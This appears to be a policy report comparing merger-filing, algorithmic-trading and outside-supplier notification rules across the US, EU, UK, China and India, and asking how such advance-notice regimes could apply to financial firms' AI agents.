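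Stapp adds that companies may have made more small deals simply because they no longer had to pay for filings. That does not fit the pattern very well, because buyers from other industries saved the same paperwork, yet mergers between companies in different industries did not increase in the same way. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*, a later study of the same reform, also associates it with more same-industry deals and more repeat buyers. But it finds a shift towards larger deals too, and very different responses in manufacturing and services, so companies buying small rivals unnoticed is probably not the full explanation.

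Wollmann's newer work on kidney dialysis provides some of the missing evidence on harm. Dialysis patients need treatment several times a week, so they use a clinic near home, and a clinic worth $3–5 million can be the only competitor in town. Medicare largely sets the price, so clinics compete on quality. About 4,000 clinics were acquired between 1996 and 2017, roughly half of them in deals that had to be reported. The FTC forced a sale in almost 90% of the reported acquisitions that would have left a highly concentrated local market. It almost never did so for exempt acquisitions with the same effect, even when the buyer gained a monopoly.

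Patients did worse after the exempt deals that most reduced local competition. Survival rates fell by 2 percentage points from a base of 86%, and hospitalisation rates rose by 4 points from 64%. Wollmann estimates that making every dialysis merger reportable would have produced about $2.1 billion in benefits for $10 million in extra agency costs. To model the benefits, he assumes the FTC would have policed the exempt deals as it policed the reported ones, and he leaves out companies' filing costs. Even so, those costs would have to be enormous to reverse the result for dialysis. Other industries may differ because few have such small markets or frail customers.

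### Avoiding the threshold

Companies also structure deals to avoid having to file. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021) summarises a study of acquisitions that appear to have escaped review in this way. After such deals, product prices rose, and so did the share prices of the buyer's competitors. The rise in competitors' share prices suggests that the deals let the whole industry charge more, because a merger that made the buyer more efficient would normally hurt its competitors.

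Some deals avoid the form of a merger. In a "reverse acquihire", one company hires another's key employees and licenses its technology without buying the company. In March 2026 the American agencies asked the public whether the filing rules should cover these arrangements. In 2024 the CMA used its flexible powers to treat Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection as a merger, which it then cleared.

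The EU's experience with Illumina shows the difficulty of reviewing a merger that falls below an authority's own notification thresholds. In September 2020 Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, agreed to buy Grail, which was developing a blood test for cancer. Grail had no sales in Europe, so the deal met neither the EU's thresholds nor those of any member state. The Commission invited national authorities to refer the deal to it anyway, and France did so. Illumina completed the purchase in August 2021 while the review was still open. The Commission prohibited the merger, fined Illumina €432 million for closing early and ordered it to sell Grail.

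On 3 September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had never had jurisdiction, because national authorities could not refer a merger they had no power to review under their own law. The Court stressed predictability, since companies must be able to work out easily whether they have to file. The Commission withdrew its decisions, including the fine, but Illumina had already spun off Grail.

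The judgment left room for call-in powers that national law explicitly grants. Italy used such a power to refer Nvidia's purchase of the software company Run:ai to the Commission, which cleared the deal in December 2024. Nvidia challenged that referral in court too. Companies can plan around a predictable threshold, and an authority that wants an exception for hard cases needs its legislature to write one in advance.

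### The longer American form

The content of American merger filings barely changed for 46 years. In October 2024 the FTC voted 5–0 for a much longer form, which took effect on 10 February 2025. The new form required companies to describe their lines of business, including products still in development, to show where they compete or supply each other (FTC, 2024). They also had to disclose certain investors in the buyer and hand over more internal documents about competition. The FTC believed that the lack of this information had impeded its detection of harmful mergers.

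The FTC estimated that the average filing would take 105 hours under its new form, instead of 37. *FTC Significantly Revises Its Premerger Notification Requirements While Departing from Original Proposal*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that the increase would be 121 hours for companies that compete with or supply each other. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce sued, and a federal judge in Texas struck down the form on 12 February 2026.

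The Act lets the FTC demand only what is "necessary and appropriate", and the US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) held that the benefits of a new form must therefore reasonably outweigh its costs. The official estimate of those costs was $139.3 million a year, based on 68 extra hours at $583 an hour for each of 3,515 filings. Every filer would pay the extra cost, though about 92% of reported deals lead to no investigation. The FTC's lawyer was asked repeatedly but could not name one illegal merger since 1978 that the FTC would have caught with the new form.

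The FTC called this test "insanely lofty". On 17 February it asked the judge to suspend his ruling, arguing that he had demanded the wrong kind of proof, according to WilmerHale's *A Very Merry [Un]birthday to the New HSR Form* (2026). He refused the next day, and the FTC appealed. The FTC has a point, since an authority cannot easily list what it failed to notice. But it could have shown which new question would have exposed mergers that later proved harmful. It tried to do this with a study of hospital mergers that had raised prices, but the court observed that the FTC had sent second requests in those cases. It had spotted the mergers and let them through because it lacked money or strong evidence or had misjudged them, and a new form would not have fixed those problems.

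The FTC also argued that better filings would spare companies second requests, which a 2014 American Bar Association estimate found took nearly eight months and cost recipients $4.3 million on average. At that price, the new form would have had to spare about 32 recipients a year to cover its cost to filers, but the agencies issue second requests in only around 50 deals a year. This calculation leaves out the value of catching harmful mergers, which could be far larger, but the FTC could not document that benefit.

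Companies have gone back to the old form, although the agencies still accept the new one. An appeals court paused the FTC's appeal on 26 May at the agency's request. The FTC said it was considering revisions and aimed to publish any new proposal by the end of 2026, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *HSR Update* (2026). The agency does not appear to have published one by early December.

### Does the comparison with AI agents hold?

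A merger happens once, on a known date, and is hard to reverse. By contrast, a bank could give its AI savings agent to 500 customers on Monday and to five million by Friday, replace the underlying model a month later, and switch the agent off at any time. A filing about an agent would therefore go out of date more easily than a merger filing, which generally stays accurate until the deal closes.

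The off switch weakens the case for a waiting period, but less than it first appears to. Switching off the savings agent stops further transfers but doesn't reverse the ones it has already made. If the agent had moved enough deposits out of a weak bank over a weekend, the bank might not reopen on Monday. So whether an agent's actions can be reversed matters more than whether its launch can. A supervisor can wait until after launch to review an agent that sets up standing orders, since the customer can cancel them. Instant payments to strangers are much more like a completed merger, which is hard to undo.

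Financial supervisors also need a waiting period less than the FTC does, because they have stronger powers over the firms they oversee. The FTC must persuade a judge before it can stop a deal, whereas the FCA can impose restrictions on an authorised firm directly, and in urgent cases immediately. For instance, it could tell a bank to stop taking on customers for an agent while it investigated, much as the CMA holds two businesses separate. But the FCA may not know that the agent exists. This suggests a notify-and-proceed rule with a power to intervene, at least for firms already under supervision, though technology companies outside the FCA's reach are a harder case.

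Wollmann's main finding, that authorities rarely act on what nobody reports to them, is the part of the merger evidence that applies best to AI agents. It probably overstates what notification would add at the largest banks, whose supervisors may hear about an agent anyway. It fits small lenders and payments start-ups better, because regulators could miss an agent there, as they could miss the sale of a dialysis clinic, if nobody had to report it.

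Firms would probably avoid notification thresholds more often with agents than with mergers. A buyer and a seller negotiate a merger's price, and bringing it below $133.9 million takes some effort. But a firm sets its agent's spending cap by itself, and could split one agent into ten smaller ones in an afternoon. Any notification trigger for agents would have to account for this, perhaps by adding up everything that runs on the same system.

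The two-stage design transfers more easily to AI agents. Under American merger law, every company that files submits a moderate amount of information, and about one in fifty must then submit much more. A supervisor could likewise require a short notice about every covered agent, then demand test results and logs for the few that raised concerns. Choosing those few would be difficult, because supervisors have not yet agreed on an equivalent to the merger standard, which is whether a deal may substantially lessen competition. Merger officials also have decades of cases to guide them.

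## What do traders have to report before using an algorithm?

Several countries already require traders to report that they use algorithms, and these rules are the closest existing model for advance notice of AI agents. An EU trading firm must tell its supervisors that it trades by algorithm, but has to describe the algorithms only if they ask. A Chinese trader must report its strategy and software, and may not start until a broker or an exchange has confirmed the report. Indian exchanges register individual algorithms and issue identifiers for their orders. The US derivatives regulator proposed in 2015 to register more algorithmic traders, but withdrew the plan in 2020 after a long dispute over source code.

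A hypothetical trading firm has for years used a conventional program that splits large share orders into small ones. Over a weekend, it replaces the program with an AI agent that decides for itself which shares to trade, when and in what amounts. We can compare the rules by asking who outside the firm would know about the change by Monday morning under each one.

### The EU's notice

The EU duty is in Article 17 of MiFID II, the directive that governs investment firms and exchanges. A firm that engages in algorithmic trading must notify its home country's supervisor and the supervisor of each exchange or other trading venue where it does so as a member. A Dutch firm that trades this way in Frankfurt and Paris must therefore notify three authorities. It does not have to file a separate notice for each algorithm.

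Article 17 sets no deadline for the notice and does not specify its contents. ESMA, the EU's markets supervisor, found in its *MiFID II consultation paper on algorithmic trading* (December 2020) that only a few national supervisors had set their own time limits. It proposed that the directive require notice "without undue delay", and repeated the proposal in its *MiFID II/MiFIR review report on Algorithmic Trading* (2021). That wording would not clearly require advance notice, because a firm that started using an algorithm on Monday and notified its supervisor on Tuesday could argue that it had not delayed.

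The notices can be very short. At least seven authorities accepted a free-format email or letter, according to FIA's *MiFID II*, a trade association's list of filing procedures from when EU rules still covered the UK. The Czech central bank wanted an official letter that identified the firm and stated its intention to trade algorithmically. Belgium's supervisor also asked which venues the firm would use and whether its algorithms were market makers, which continuously offer both to buy and to sell.

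The home supervisor may then require the firm to describe its strategies, the limits on its systems, its main risk controls and its tests, either once or regularly. The firm must keep records that allow the supervisor to check compliance. High-frequency traders, who can send large numbers of orders within fractions of a second, must also store a time-sequenced record of every order, including cancelled ones.

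On paper this resembles the two stages of American merger review, but EU supervisors seldom used the second stage. ESMA found in 2020 that only a limited number requested the details, mostly during periodic inspections, and that only a handful did so regularly. Supervisors also had very little contact with one another about the firms they shared. Algorithmic trading firms are concentrated in some member states, so requests may have been rare partly because many supervisors had few firms to ask about.

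ESMA's 2021 review counted 246 notices from firms to their home supervisors and 911 to the supervisors of the venues where they traded, across 18 countries, so the average firm traded by algorithm on about four venues. Germany received 81 of the home notices, while eight countries received three or fewer each. On the largest venues, typically between 42% and 60% of members had given notice of algorithmic trading. Supervisors can use these notices to identify which firms to watch, but can't learn from them what the firms' algorithms do.

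ESMA therefore drafted a standard form with 18 fields. It has space for the number of algorithms of each type, a description of each strategy and any dependence between them. ESMA encouraged firms to start using the form voluntarily right away. Making it compulsory required a change to RTS 6, the technical standard that sets out Article 17's requirements in detail.

Some automated trading falls outside the notification duty. Article 17 applies to trading on venues, so a bank that uses an algorithm to quote prices directly to its clients does not have to report it. In 2021, ESMA proposed extending the duty to some of those banks. A broker that lets clients send orders to an exchange through its own membership must notify supervisors that it offers this access, but ESMA found no legal requirement to report even the number of clients who use it. If one of those clients ran an AI agent and was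 not itself an investment firm, supervisors would not learn of the agent from a notice.

### What counts as an algorithm in the EU

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) defines an algorithm as a set of computerised rules that determines at least one parameter of an order by itself, such as its timing, price or quantity. ESMA warns that without a shared definition, firms may under-report their algorithms and skip the controls, tests and documentation that the law requires. It considers this risk greater when an algorithm is embedded in another company's software.

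ESMA counts trading as algorithmic even when a trader must authorise orders before they go to the exchange, because a computer has still set the price or the amount. It expects some firms that work this way to argue otherwise. Software that only alerts a trader to an opportunity is exempt, as long as no algorithm then executes the trade.

Under this test, Robinhood customers' trading agents would stay in scope even with the approval setting turned on, because the software would still pick the shares and the amount. The test's drawback is its breadth, because professional trading without algorithms is now the exception, according to ESMA. When nearly every trading firm has to send the same notice, it does little to help a supervisor decide where to look.

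Defining a strategy is harder. ESMA describes it as decision logic that pursues a defined trading objective through one or more algorithms and results in observable trading behaviour. Firms currently decide for themselves what counts as one strategy. Some may define strategies too broadly, treating many instruments and venues as one, while others may define them so narrowly that they claim to have thousands. Either practice makes it difficult to compare firms and to trace disorderly trading to the strategy that caused it, especially when a firm runs several algorithms at once. ESMA gives no figures for how common these practices are.

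This definition would be even harder to apply to AI agents. An agent with a loose goal, such as steady profits with limited losses, might exploit price gaps between exchanges one day and trade on company news two days later, so its owner could honestly report one strategy or many.

Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI, so ESMA relies on duties that firms already have. Every year a firm must assess its own trading systems and write a validation report. ESMA wants the firm to go through RTS 6 article by article and state whether it considers itself compliant with each. The risk management function is primarily responsible for the work, and senior management must approve it. Supervisors should check how the firm has accounted for its use of AI. Compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of the firm's algorithms, so ESMA concludes that the algorithms should be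 explainable.

ESMA also says that some firms already use an AI model, which may be generative, to produce trading signals. A conventional algorithm then turns these signals into orders, often without human intervention. ESMA expects firms to consider the risks of such signals when they set pre-trade controls, such as maximum order sizes. A firm that buys the algorithm from a supplier remains fully responsible for these controls.

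The annual assessment contains much of what a supervisor would want to know about an agent, but the firm only has to send it if asked. In 2020 only a minority of supervisors asked for it. Those that did found the reports hard to compare, because firms used their own formats and very different levels of detail. ESMA suggested then that firms should submit the assessments, perhaps every two years instead of annually. The 2026 briefing, which grew partly out of a review after the 2022 Nordic flash crash, does not create new duties. ESMA (2026) presented it as a non-binding tool to bring national supervisors' practices closer together.

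The firm that replaced its program with an AI agent would probably not send a new notice to anyone in the EU. It has already told its supervisors that it trades by algorithm, and Article 17 does not expressly require an update. It would have to test the agent first and record the change, but supervisors would see those records only if they asked for them.

### China's "report first, trade later"

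China requires a fuller report and a confirmation before trading starts. Its securities law requires program traders to report to the exchange, according to the drafting notes to its 2024 trading rules. The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), the national markets supervisor, proposed advance reports and checks in a 2015 draft. The stock exchanges set up a reporting system in September 2023, and the CSRC's rules took effect on 8 October 2024, according to Conventus Law's *CSRC Issues the Administrative Rules for Program Trading in the Securities Market* (2024).

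Program trading means any trading on an exchange in which a computer program automatically generates or sends the orders. Simmons & Simmons' *CSRC's New Rules on Programme Trading in China* concludes that a fund manager who makes every investment decision personally is still likely to be covered if software carries the decisions out. Under the Shanghai Stock Exchange's implementation rules (2025), which also apply to individual investors, every program trader reports:

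- the account, including the investor's name, the broker and any firm that manages the product
- the amount and source of the money in the account, and how much of it is borrowed
- the type and main content of the trading strategy, how the program executes orders, and the most orders it will send in a second and in a day
- the name, version and developer of the software
- contact details for the investor and the broker.

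A trader counts as high-frequency if a single account reaches 300 orders and cancellations in a second or 20,000 in a day. High-frequency traders must also report the location of their servers and submit a test report on the system and a contingency plan for failures. Certain fund managers and foreign institutions are exempt from these extra requirements if they use algorithms only to split up large orders. The exchanges in Shenzhen and Beijing adopted the same thresholds in July 2025, according to Global Times' *China's stock exchanges ramp up scrutiny of program trading*.

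Traders report to a broker or to the exchange, depending on how they reach the market. A broker's client reports to the broker, which must check the information thoroughly, including who is really behind the account. The client may start once the broker confirms the report, and the broker then has five trading days to pass it to the exchange. Brokers trading for themselves, and fund managers and insurers with their own access, report to the exchange and wait for its confirmation. For most investors, a private company does the checking before launch, and the exchange may learn about the algorithm only after it has begun to trade.

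### When confirmation becomes approval

Under the Shanghai exchange's rules, accepting a report implies no judgement about whether the strategy or system is safe, reliable or lawful. In principle, the exchange checks the paperwork, while the trader is responsible for the strategy itself and has to promise that it complies with the rules.

In China, a trader who needs the exchange's confirmation cannot start without it. The exchange must confirm promptly, but its rules set no period after which silence counts as consent. A broker that hears nothing has to keep its program switched off, whereas the parties to an American merger can proceed once the waiting period ends. An exchange with doubts about a strategy could delay it by asking another question. This gives the exchange some of the power of a licensing authority without the published criteria that usually limit one.

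China's futures rules, in force since 9 October 2025, come closer to requiring approval. Chambers (2025) describes their principle as "report first, trade later" and interprets the exchange's role as substantive review rather than simple filing. Futures brokers check their clients' reports and pass them to the exchange, and clients may trade only after the exchange has confirmed. Conventus Law notes that non-broker members who trade directly on a futures exchange must also wait for its confirmation.

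The futures exchanges ask ordinary program traders for less, however. These traders must describe their software and how it executes orders, but only high-frequency traders have to describe their strategies. The triggers for reporting have also been informal, with exchanges typically telling brokers that a client must report after placing five or more orders within a second at least five times in a day.

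### Changes and checks in China

A trader on the Shanghai exchange must report material changes, which include a new main strategy, new software, a different maximum order rate and a marked change in account size. A client has until the fifth trading day of the following month to tell the broker, and the broker then has another five trading days to tell the exchange.

The firm with the new agent has changed both its strategy and its software, so it would have to report. But if it made the switch in the first weekend of March, its broker might not hear until early April, and the exchange might not hear until mid-April. The rules require newcomers to report before they trade, but often let existing traders report afterwards. As a partial safeguard, a broker must act if it finds that a client's system is not the one it tested and assessed, for instance by refusing the client's orders.

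The Shanghai exchange also uses the reports after launch. It regularly compares each trader's behaviour with the strategy and order rate the trader reported, and concentrates inspections on those that refuse to correct a mismatch. It can warn a trader or suspend the account. For AI agents, this comparison may be the most useful feature of the Chinese system, because a supervisor that knows what an agent is supposed to do can notice when it starts doing something else, even if the firm hasn't noticed or reported the change.

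The reporting form for investors who reach Shanghai through Hong Kong shows how a trigger could take autonomy into account. The exchange introduced it to treat foreign and domestic investors alike, as described in Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Issues Self-regulatory Rules to Promote Comprehensive Program Trading Oversight*. According to Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Instructions for the SSE Program Trading Reporting Form*, a program trader must file if any one of several conditions applies:

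- a computer determines every critical element of an order, including the security, direction, size, price and timing
- the trader places at least ten orders within a second, on at least ten occasions in a day
- the trader deals in an average of at least 50 Shanghai stocks a day and turns over its holdings at an annual rate of 30 times or more
- the trader uses software that it developed itself or had customised.

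The exchange can add other cases. Investors who use a Hong Kong broker's standard software with limited automation don't have to file unless they meet one of these conditions. The first condition would apply to an AI agent that makes all its own decisions, even if it trades slowly, and the last would apply to most agents that customers build themselves.

The form still has weaknesses when the algorithm uses AI. It lists eight strategies, from index tracking to arbitrage, and has a box for others. Traders report who developed the software but not which AI model it relies on. If fifty funds each wrote their own program around the same model, their forms could list fifty different developers without showing that the programs share a model.

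The form also sets numerical thresholds for some material changes, which makes compliance easier to judge. An investor must report if the account grows to at least five times its original size or shrinks by at least half, provided the change is at least 10 million yuan. The money an AI agent controls would be easier to measure than a change in its reasoning.

### India's algorithm identifiers

India registers the algorithms themselves. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the national markets supervisor, set out the system in a circular of 4 February 2025, *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading*. Brokers need an exchange's permission for each algorithm they offer to retail customers, and every algorithmic order must carry an identifier from the exchange. SEBI first planned to start in August 2025, but later gave brokers interim deadlines and applied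 the whole framework to all of them from 1 April 2026.

SEBI puts algorithms into two classes, white-box and black-box. The customer can see the logic of a white-box algorithm and could reproduce its result, as with a program that buys a set number of shares every hour. The provider of a black-box algorithm, whose logic the customer cannot see, must register with SEBI as a research analyst and keep a research report on each such algorithm. If the provider changes the logic, it must register the algorithm again as a new one.

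Customers who write their own algorithms have to register them through their brokers only if the algorithms send more than ten orders a second, the threshold set in the industry's implementation standards. Orders from slower algorithms carry a generic identifier, which shows that a program sent them but not which program.

If an algorithm causes problems, an Indian exchange can use its identifier to block all its orders, whichever customer they come from, without stopping other trading. Many supervisors lack this control, which is much less drastic than the market-wide kill switches the Bank of England is considering.

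Most AI agents would probably count as black boxes, since a customer cannot reproduce a large language model's reasoning from a published rule. If the firm in the example sold its algorithm to Indian retail customers, it would need a new registration before Monday, and the exchange would know about the agent in advance. That is the strongest result in any of the four systems, but India gets it by approving each product in advance, which is much closer to licensing than to notification. An agent that kept learning could need a new registration every few weeks, unless SEBI decided that ordinary learning did not change the logic.

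The speed threshold is poorly suited to AI agents. Exchanges care about order rates because a burst of messages can overload their systems. A customer's home-made agent that sends one order a minute doesn't pose that risk and needs no registration, but it could still lose the customer's savings within hours.

### The American dispute over source code

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises US derivatives markets, proposed Regulation AT in November 2015. The proposal would have required unregistered firms to register with the CFTC if they used algorithms to trade futures with their own money through direct electronic access to an exchange. It would also have required algorithmic traders to control risks, test their systems and keep a repository of their source code, with a history of changes.

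Access to source code became the main obstacle. The CFTC and the Department of Justice could have inspected the code like any other business record, without a subpoena. The argument for access was that investigators trying to reconstruct a market disruption need to know a program's instructions, which a firm that kept no history might be unable to provide. Trading firms replied that source code was among their most valuable secrets and that a leak or a hack of government computers could destroy its value. They also wanted to keep the legal protections that come with a subpoena.

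The CFTC offered a compromise in November 2016. Staff would need a subpoena or a "special call" approved by the commissioners, and the rule would cover only firms that traded an average of at least 20,000 contracts a day. J. Christopher Giancarlo, the commissioner who voted against it, thought that a special call still denied firms the protection of a subpoena. He led the agency from 2017, and the proposal went no further.

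In June 2020, the CFTC voted 3–2 to withdraw Regulation AT. That December it instead adopted broad principles that require exchanges to apply risk controls to electronic orders and report significant disruptions. The CFTC therefore hears about a dangerous algorithm from the exchange, after the algorithm has caused a disruption.

A notification duty for AI agents could avoid this dispute by not requiring source code. The EU and China ask for descriptions of strategies, and the Shanghai exchange requires brokers to keep clients' reports confidential. Source code would also reveal less about an AI agent than about a conventional algorithm, because the agent's behaviour depends largely on a trained model, the instructions it receives and the tools it can use. A firm that rents its model from OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't have the model's internals to hand over.

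Since January 2017, FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, has required brokers' staff to register as securities traders and pass an exam if they are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic strategy in shares. Those who supervise or direct that work day to day must register too. FINRA wanted these people to know the trading rules that their programs could break. The requirement applies to people associated with member brokers, so an engineer at an AI company who trains the model behind an agent would not normally have to sit the exam.

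In the US, the firm with the new agent would not have to tell a supervisor about the swap. If the firm were a FINRA member, FINRA would know the name of the person responsible for the agent but not necessarily that the agent existed.

### The four designs side by side

| Feature | EU: Article 17 | China: Shanghai share trading | India: retail algorithms | US: FINRA registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
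| Trigger | Algorithmic trading on a venue | A program generates or sends orders | A broker offers an algorithm, or a customer's own exceeds ten orders a second | A person designs or significantly modifies a share-trading algorithm, or supervises that work |
| Filer | Investment firm | Trader, often through a broker | Broker | Broker, for its staff |
| Timing | No deadline in the directive | Before first use | Before first use | Before the person takes up the role |
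| Content | Not specified; details on request | Account, funding, strategy, order rates and software | The algorithm and its logic or class | The person's details and an exam |
| Effect of silence | Trading may continue | Trading may not start | The algorithm may not start | The person may not take up the role |
| Duty to update | None stated in Article 17 | Material changes, by the fifth trading day of the next month | Changes need approval first | Changes to the person's details |
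| Penalty | Fines, with a legal maximum of at least €5 million for companies | Warnings, or suspension of the account | Discipline of the broker; the exchange can also block the algorithm | Fines, suspension or a bar from the industry |

### What tagging adds

EU exchanges must also identify algorithmic orders, using flags that their members attach. Firms assign a code to each algorithm and use it in their records and transaction reports. When EU countries were preparing for this system, Finextra's *Algorithmes de type francais* pointed out that each exchange would have to set up its own flagging scheme. By then, France already had a notification duty for firms that sent orders to exchanges automatically.

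Supervisors can receive a notice before an algorithm's first trade, but the notice becomes less accurate as the algorithm changes. Because tags arrive with each order, they can't give advance warning, but supervisors can use them to reconstruct which program did what. After a sudden fall in prices, investigators with tags can start from the orders that caused it instead of asking hundreds of firms what they were running.

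How informative a tag is depends on what it labels. If one firm gives a single code to a whole family of programs and another gives each small variant its own code, the codes will reproduce the confusion that ESMA found over strategies. An AI agent's behaviour may also change while its code stays the same. An exchange could still use the tag to stop the agent, but it would learn little from the tag about why the agent had begun to trade differently.

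### Evidence on results

Little evidence shows that these duties improve detection or make markets work better. No published study appears to separate the effect of notices or tags from the effect of the other rules introduced with them.

Germany acted before the rest of the EU, which might have allowed a study of how mandatory tags for algorithmic orders affect a market. But its 2013 high-frequency trading law introduced the tags together with charges for excessive numbers of orders and a licence for some traders who had not needed one. Any later change in German markets could have come from any of these measures. For example, high-frequency traders may have left because of the licence or the charges, which would have changed the market whether or not supervisors ever looked at a tag.

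ESMA's 2021 review of the EU's algorithmic trading rules found no fundamental issues and concluded that the rules had overall delivered on their objectives, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *ESMA publishes MiFID II review report on algorithmic trading* (2021). ESMA drew heavily on a consultation of market participants, many of whom argued that European markets had coped well with the turmoil at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The findings are reassuring about the rules as a whole, but they provide almost no information about the notices, which supervisors rarely followed up.

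There is slightly better evidence that written assessments can help the organisations that prepare them. Trading venues also have to assess their own systems, and a few told ESMA in 2020 that doing so had uncovered deficiencies or led to improvements, including a new trading system. ESMA noted that such results were uncommon, and venues had an incentive to present their compliance work as useful.

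Chinese officials reported just over 1,600 high-frequency accounts at the end of June 2024, more than 20% fewer than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *China to draw "red line" on algorithmic trading* (2024). Conduct that set off the exchanges' alarms for abnormal trading had also fallen by nearly 60% in three months. The reporting system was less than a year old, so it may have contributed to both declines. But the authorities were also stepping up monitoring and planning extra fees to slow high-frequency trading, and traders who knew the alarm thresholds could have stayed just below them. The alarms may also have fallen because there was less trading, rather than because traders behaved better, and the CSRC openly wanted less high-frequency trading.

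India's rules may eventually make a better test possible, like Wollmann's merger study. Researchers could compare erroneous orders or customers' losses above and below the threshold of ten orders a second, before and after the rules took full effect in April 2026. They would have to account for avoidance, because a customer can slow a program to nine orders a second by changing one line of code.

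## What do firms have to report before relying on an outside supplier?

From 18 March 2027, many of the UK's larger financial firms will have to notify their supervisors before they commit to an important outside supplier, which can include the developer of an AI model. The firms can then go ahead without waiting for a reply. EU firms have had a similar duty since January 2025, while Australia and the United States generally accept a notice after the firm has signed the contract. Supervisors can use these notices to find out which firms depend on the same supplier, but will learn little about what an AI agent may do on its own.

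### Which suppliers count in the UK

The UK rules are in the FCA's *Operational Incident and Third Party Reporting* (2026). The FCA developed them with the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers. A third party arrangement is any arrangement in which someone provides a firm with a product or service, even if the supplier belongs to the same group or the firm would never have done the work itself.

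Firms have to report only material arrangements. An arrangement is material if a disruption or a failure in the supplier's performance could:

- cause intolerable harm to the firm's clients
- pose a risk to the stability or integrity of the UK financial system, or to confidence in it
- cast serious doubt on whether the firm can meet the conditions of its authorisation, the FCA's basic principles or its rules on operational resilience.

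The FCA declined to define "intolerable" because its meaning varies between firms. It also refused to set a monetary threshold, arguing that one would be too complicated to apply to firms of such different sizes. Each firm therefore decides which suppliers are material, much as an American supplement company decides whether its ingredient is new.

Until March 2027, firms have to notify the FCA only of material outsourcing, according to the FCA's *Reporting material third party arrangements*. Outsourcing generally means paying another company to do something the firm would otherwise do itself. A bank that rents a large language model is not obviously outsourcing, since few banks would train their own. The FCA's guidance on the new rules, *Material Third Party Reporting* (2026), lists AI and machine-learning models among its examples of products that are not outsourcing but still count as third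 party arrangements. Under the new rules, firms therefore can no longer justify leaving a rented model unreported by arguing that it is not outsourcing.

Firms have to report a rented AI model only if it is material. The FCA would normally expect AI models used for trading to be material if they are key to one of the firm's important business services. It would not normally expect firms to report arrangements for electricity, office furniture or software that counts website visitors.

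The rules cover banks, building societies, insurers, the larger investment firms, exchanges, and authorised payment and e-money companies. In its 2024 consultation, the FCA estimated that these number about 2,200 of the roughly 41,500 firms it regulates directly. The other firms still have the older duty to report material outsourcing. A small consumer lender whose AI agent runs on another company's model might have nothing to file under either set of rules, and the FCA would have to rely on Principle 11 to find out about it.

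### Early notice, but no approval

The binding rule requires a firm to notify the FCA when it enters into or significantly changes a material arrangement. In the accompanying guidance, the FCA says it expects notice before the firm makes "any internal or external commitments", early enough for the two to discuss the arrangement. There is no minimum number of days' notice.

The FCA says that the notification process is not an approval mechanism and that it may not respond to every submission. Firms may proceed as soon as they have filed, so this is a notify-and-proceed rule. The PRA's *Operational resilience* (2026) takes the same position. The PRA says it is unlikely to reply unless it needs more information or wants the firm to act. In both cases it expects firms to cooperate under SS2/21, its supervisory statement on firms' use of outside suppliers.

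Early notice can help even if nobody has to approve the contract. Before signing, a bank can ask the supplier for a right to audit its systems or for a longer notice period. After signing, the bank would have to reopen the contract, and a large model developer may see little reason to agree. A supervisor that raises a concern at the draft stage is therefore much more likely to get the contract changed.

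However, firms may struggle to complete the form that early. The notice has 53 data fields, though some apply only to certain firms. The fields include the date the firm's management approved the contract, which a firm cannot know before it has committed internally. The FCA lets firms answer "not done" for risk assessments and audits, but not for the approval date. Some firms had warned the PRA that they might not have all the data when they filed. The regulators responded by splitting the notice from the annual register, but of the fields that are compulsory in the register, only the contract's end date is optional in the notice. Many firms will probably file after their management has approved the contract and just before they sign it.

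A change is significant if it materially alters the nature, scale or complexity of the risks in the arrangement. The FCA's examples include a material increase in the services provided, a new location for stored data, a change in the supplier's ownership and the replacement of a key subcontractor. The FCA does not mention a supplier moving to a new version of its software. Model developers do this every few months, and a new version can behave quite differently in the same job.

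Firms must also keep a register of all their material arrangements and submit it once a year through an FCA platform that the regulators share. The register lists the arrangements in place on 31 December, and firms have 90 days to submit it after the regulators open the submission window. Firms file each notice once, through a separate FCA portal called Connect, which passes it to the PRA or the Bank of England where relevant.

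In both documents, a firm ranks its suppliers by their distance from it in the supply chain. A company that sells to the firm directly has rank 1, that company's own supplier has rank 2, and so on. A supplier in the same group has rank 0. The firm only has to list the most critical suppliers in the chain, because a complete list for a single cloud service could include hundreds of companies.

### The argument over volume and cost

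Most of the firms and trade bodies that answered the FCA's consultation supported the proposals, though many of them attached qualifications.

| Proposal | Responses | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of a third party arrangement | 43 | 32 | 11 |
| Definition of a material arrangement | 45 | 31 | 13 |
| Notices | 31 | 23 | 8 |
| Annual register | 38 | 28 | 10 |

Critics expected many more filings once the duty extended beyond outsourcing, and said the work would take staff away from other operations. Some wanted to report only suppliers that directly affect an important business service. The FCA replied that if a new company ran a firm's secondary data centre without proper checks, hackers could steal customers' data even though no important service depended on the centre. Other respondents said they could not judge whether one supplier's failure would endanger the whole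 financial system, or could not get information about companies they had no contract with. TheCityUK, which represents the financial industry, argued that the proposals fell short of the regulators' duty to support competitiveness and growth.

As concessions, the regulators cut the number of data fields by 20%, exempted the UK branches of foreign firms from the notices (though not from the FCA's register) and dropped most arrangements within a group that involve no outside supplier. The PRA also exempted credit unions with less than £50 million in assets. The PRA thought its changes would meaningfully reduce costs relative to benefits, whereas the FCA concluded its changes to supplier reporting produced no material savings.

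The PRA also widened the duty in one respect. It had first proposed to require notices only for material suppliers that need a high degree of due diligence, risk management or governance, but it dropped that condition to match the FCA. It based its forecast of 38% more notices on the narrower version, so the actual increase could be larger, although the exemptions for branches and small credit unions reduce the number of notices.

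Chapter 4 of the FCA's policy statement puts the net present value of the new rules at between minus £16.51 million and minus £24.69 million over ten years. Net present value is the sum of all benefits minus all costs, with later years counting for less, so a negative figure means that the costs in the calculation exceed the benefits. The total also covers new rules on reporting operational incidents, such as cyber-attacks and system failures. Its parts are:

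- £12.63 million for firms to read the rules and compare them with their current practice
- £6.51 million to £14.08 million to set up supplier reporting, and then £0.04 million to £0.12 million a year to continue it
- a saving of £0.27 million a year from more efficient incident reports.

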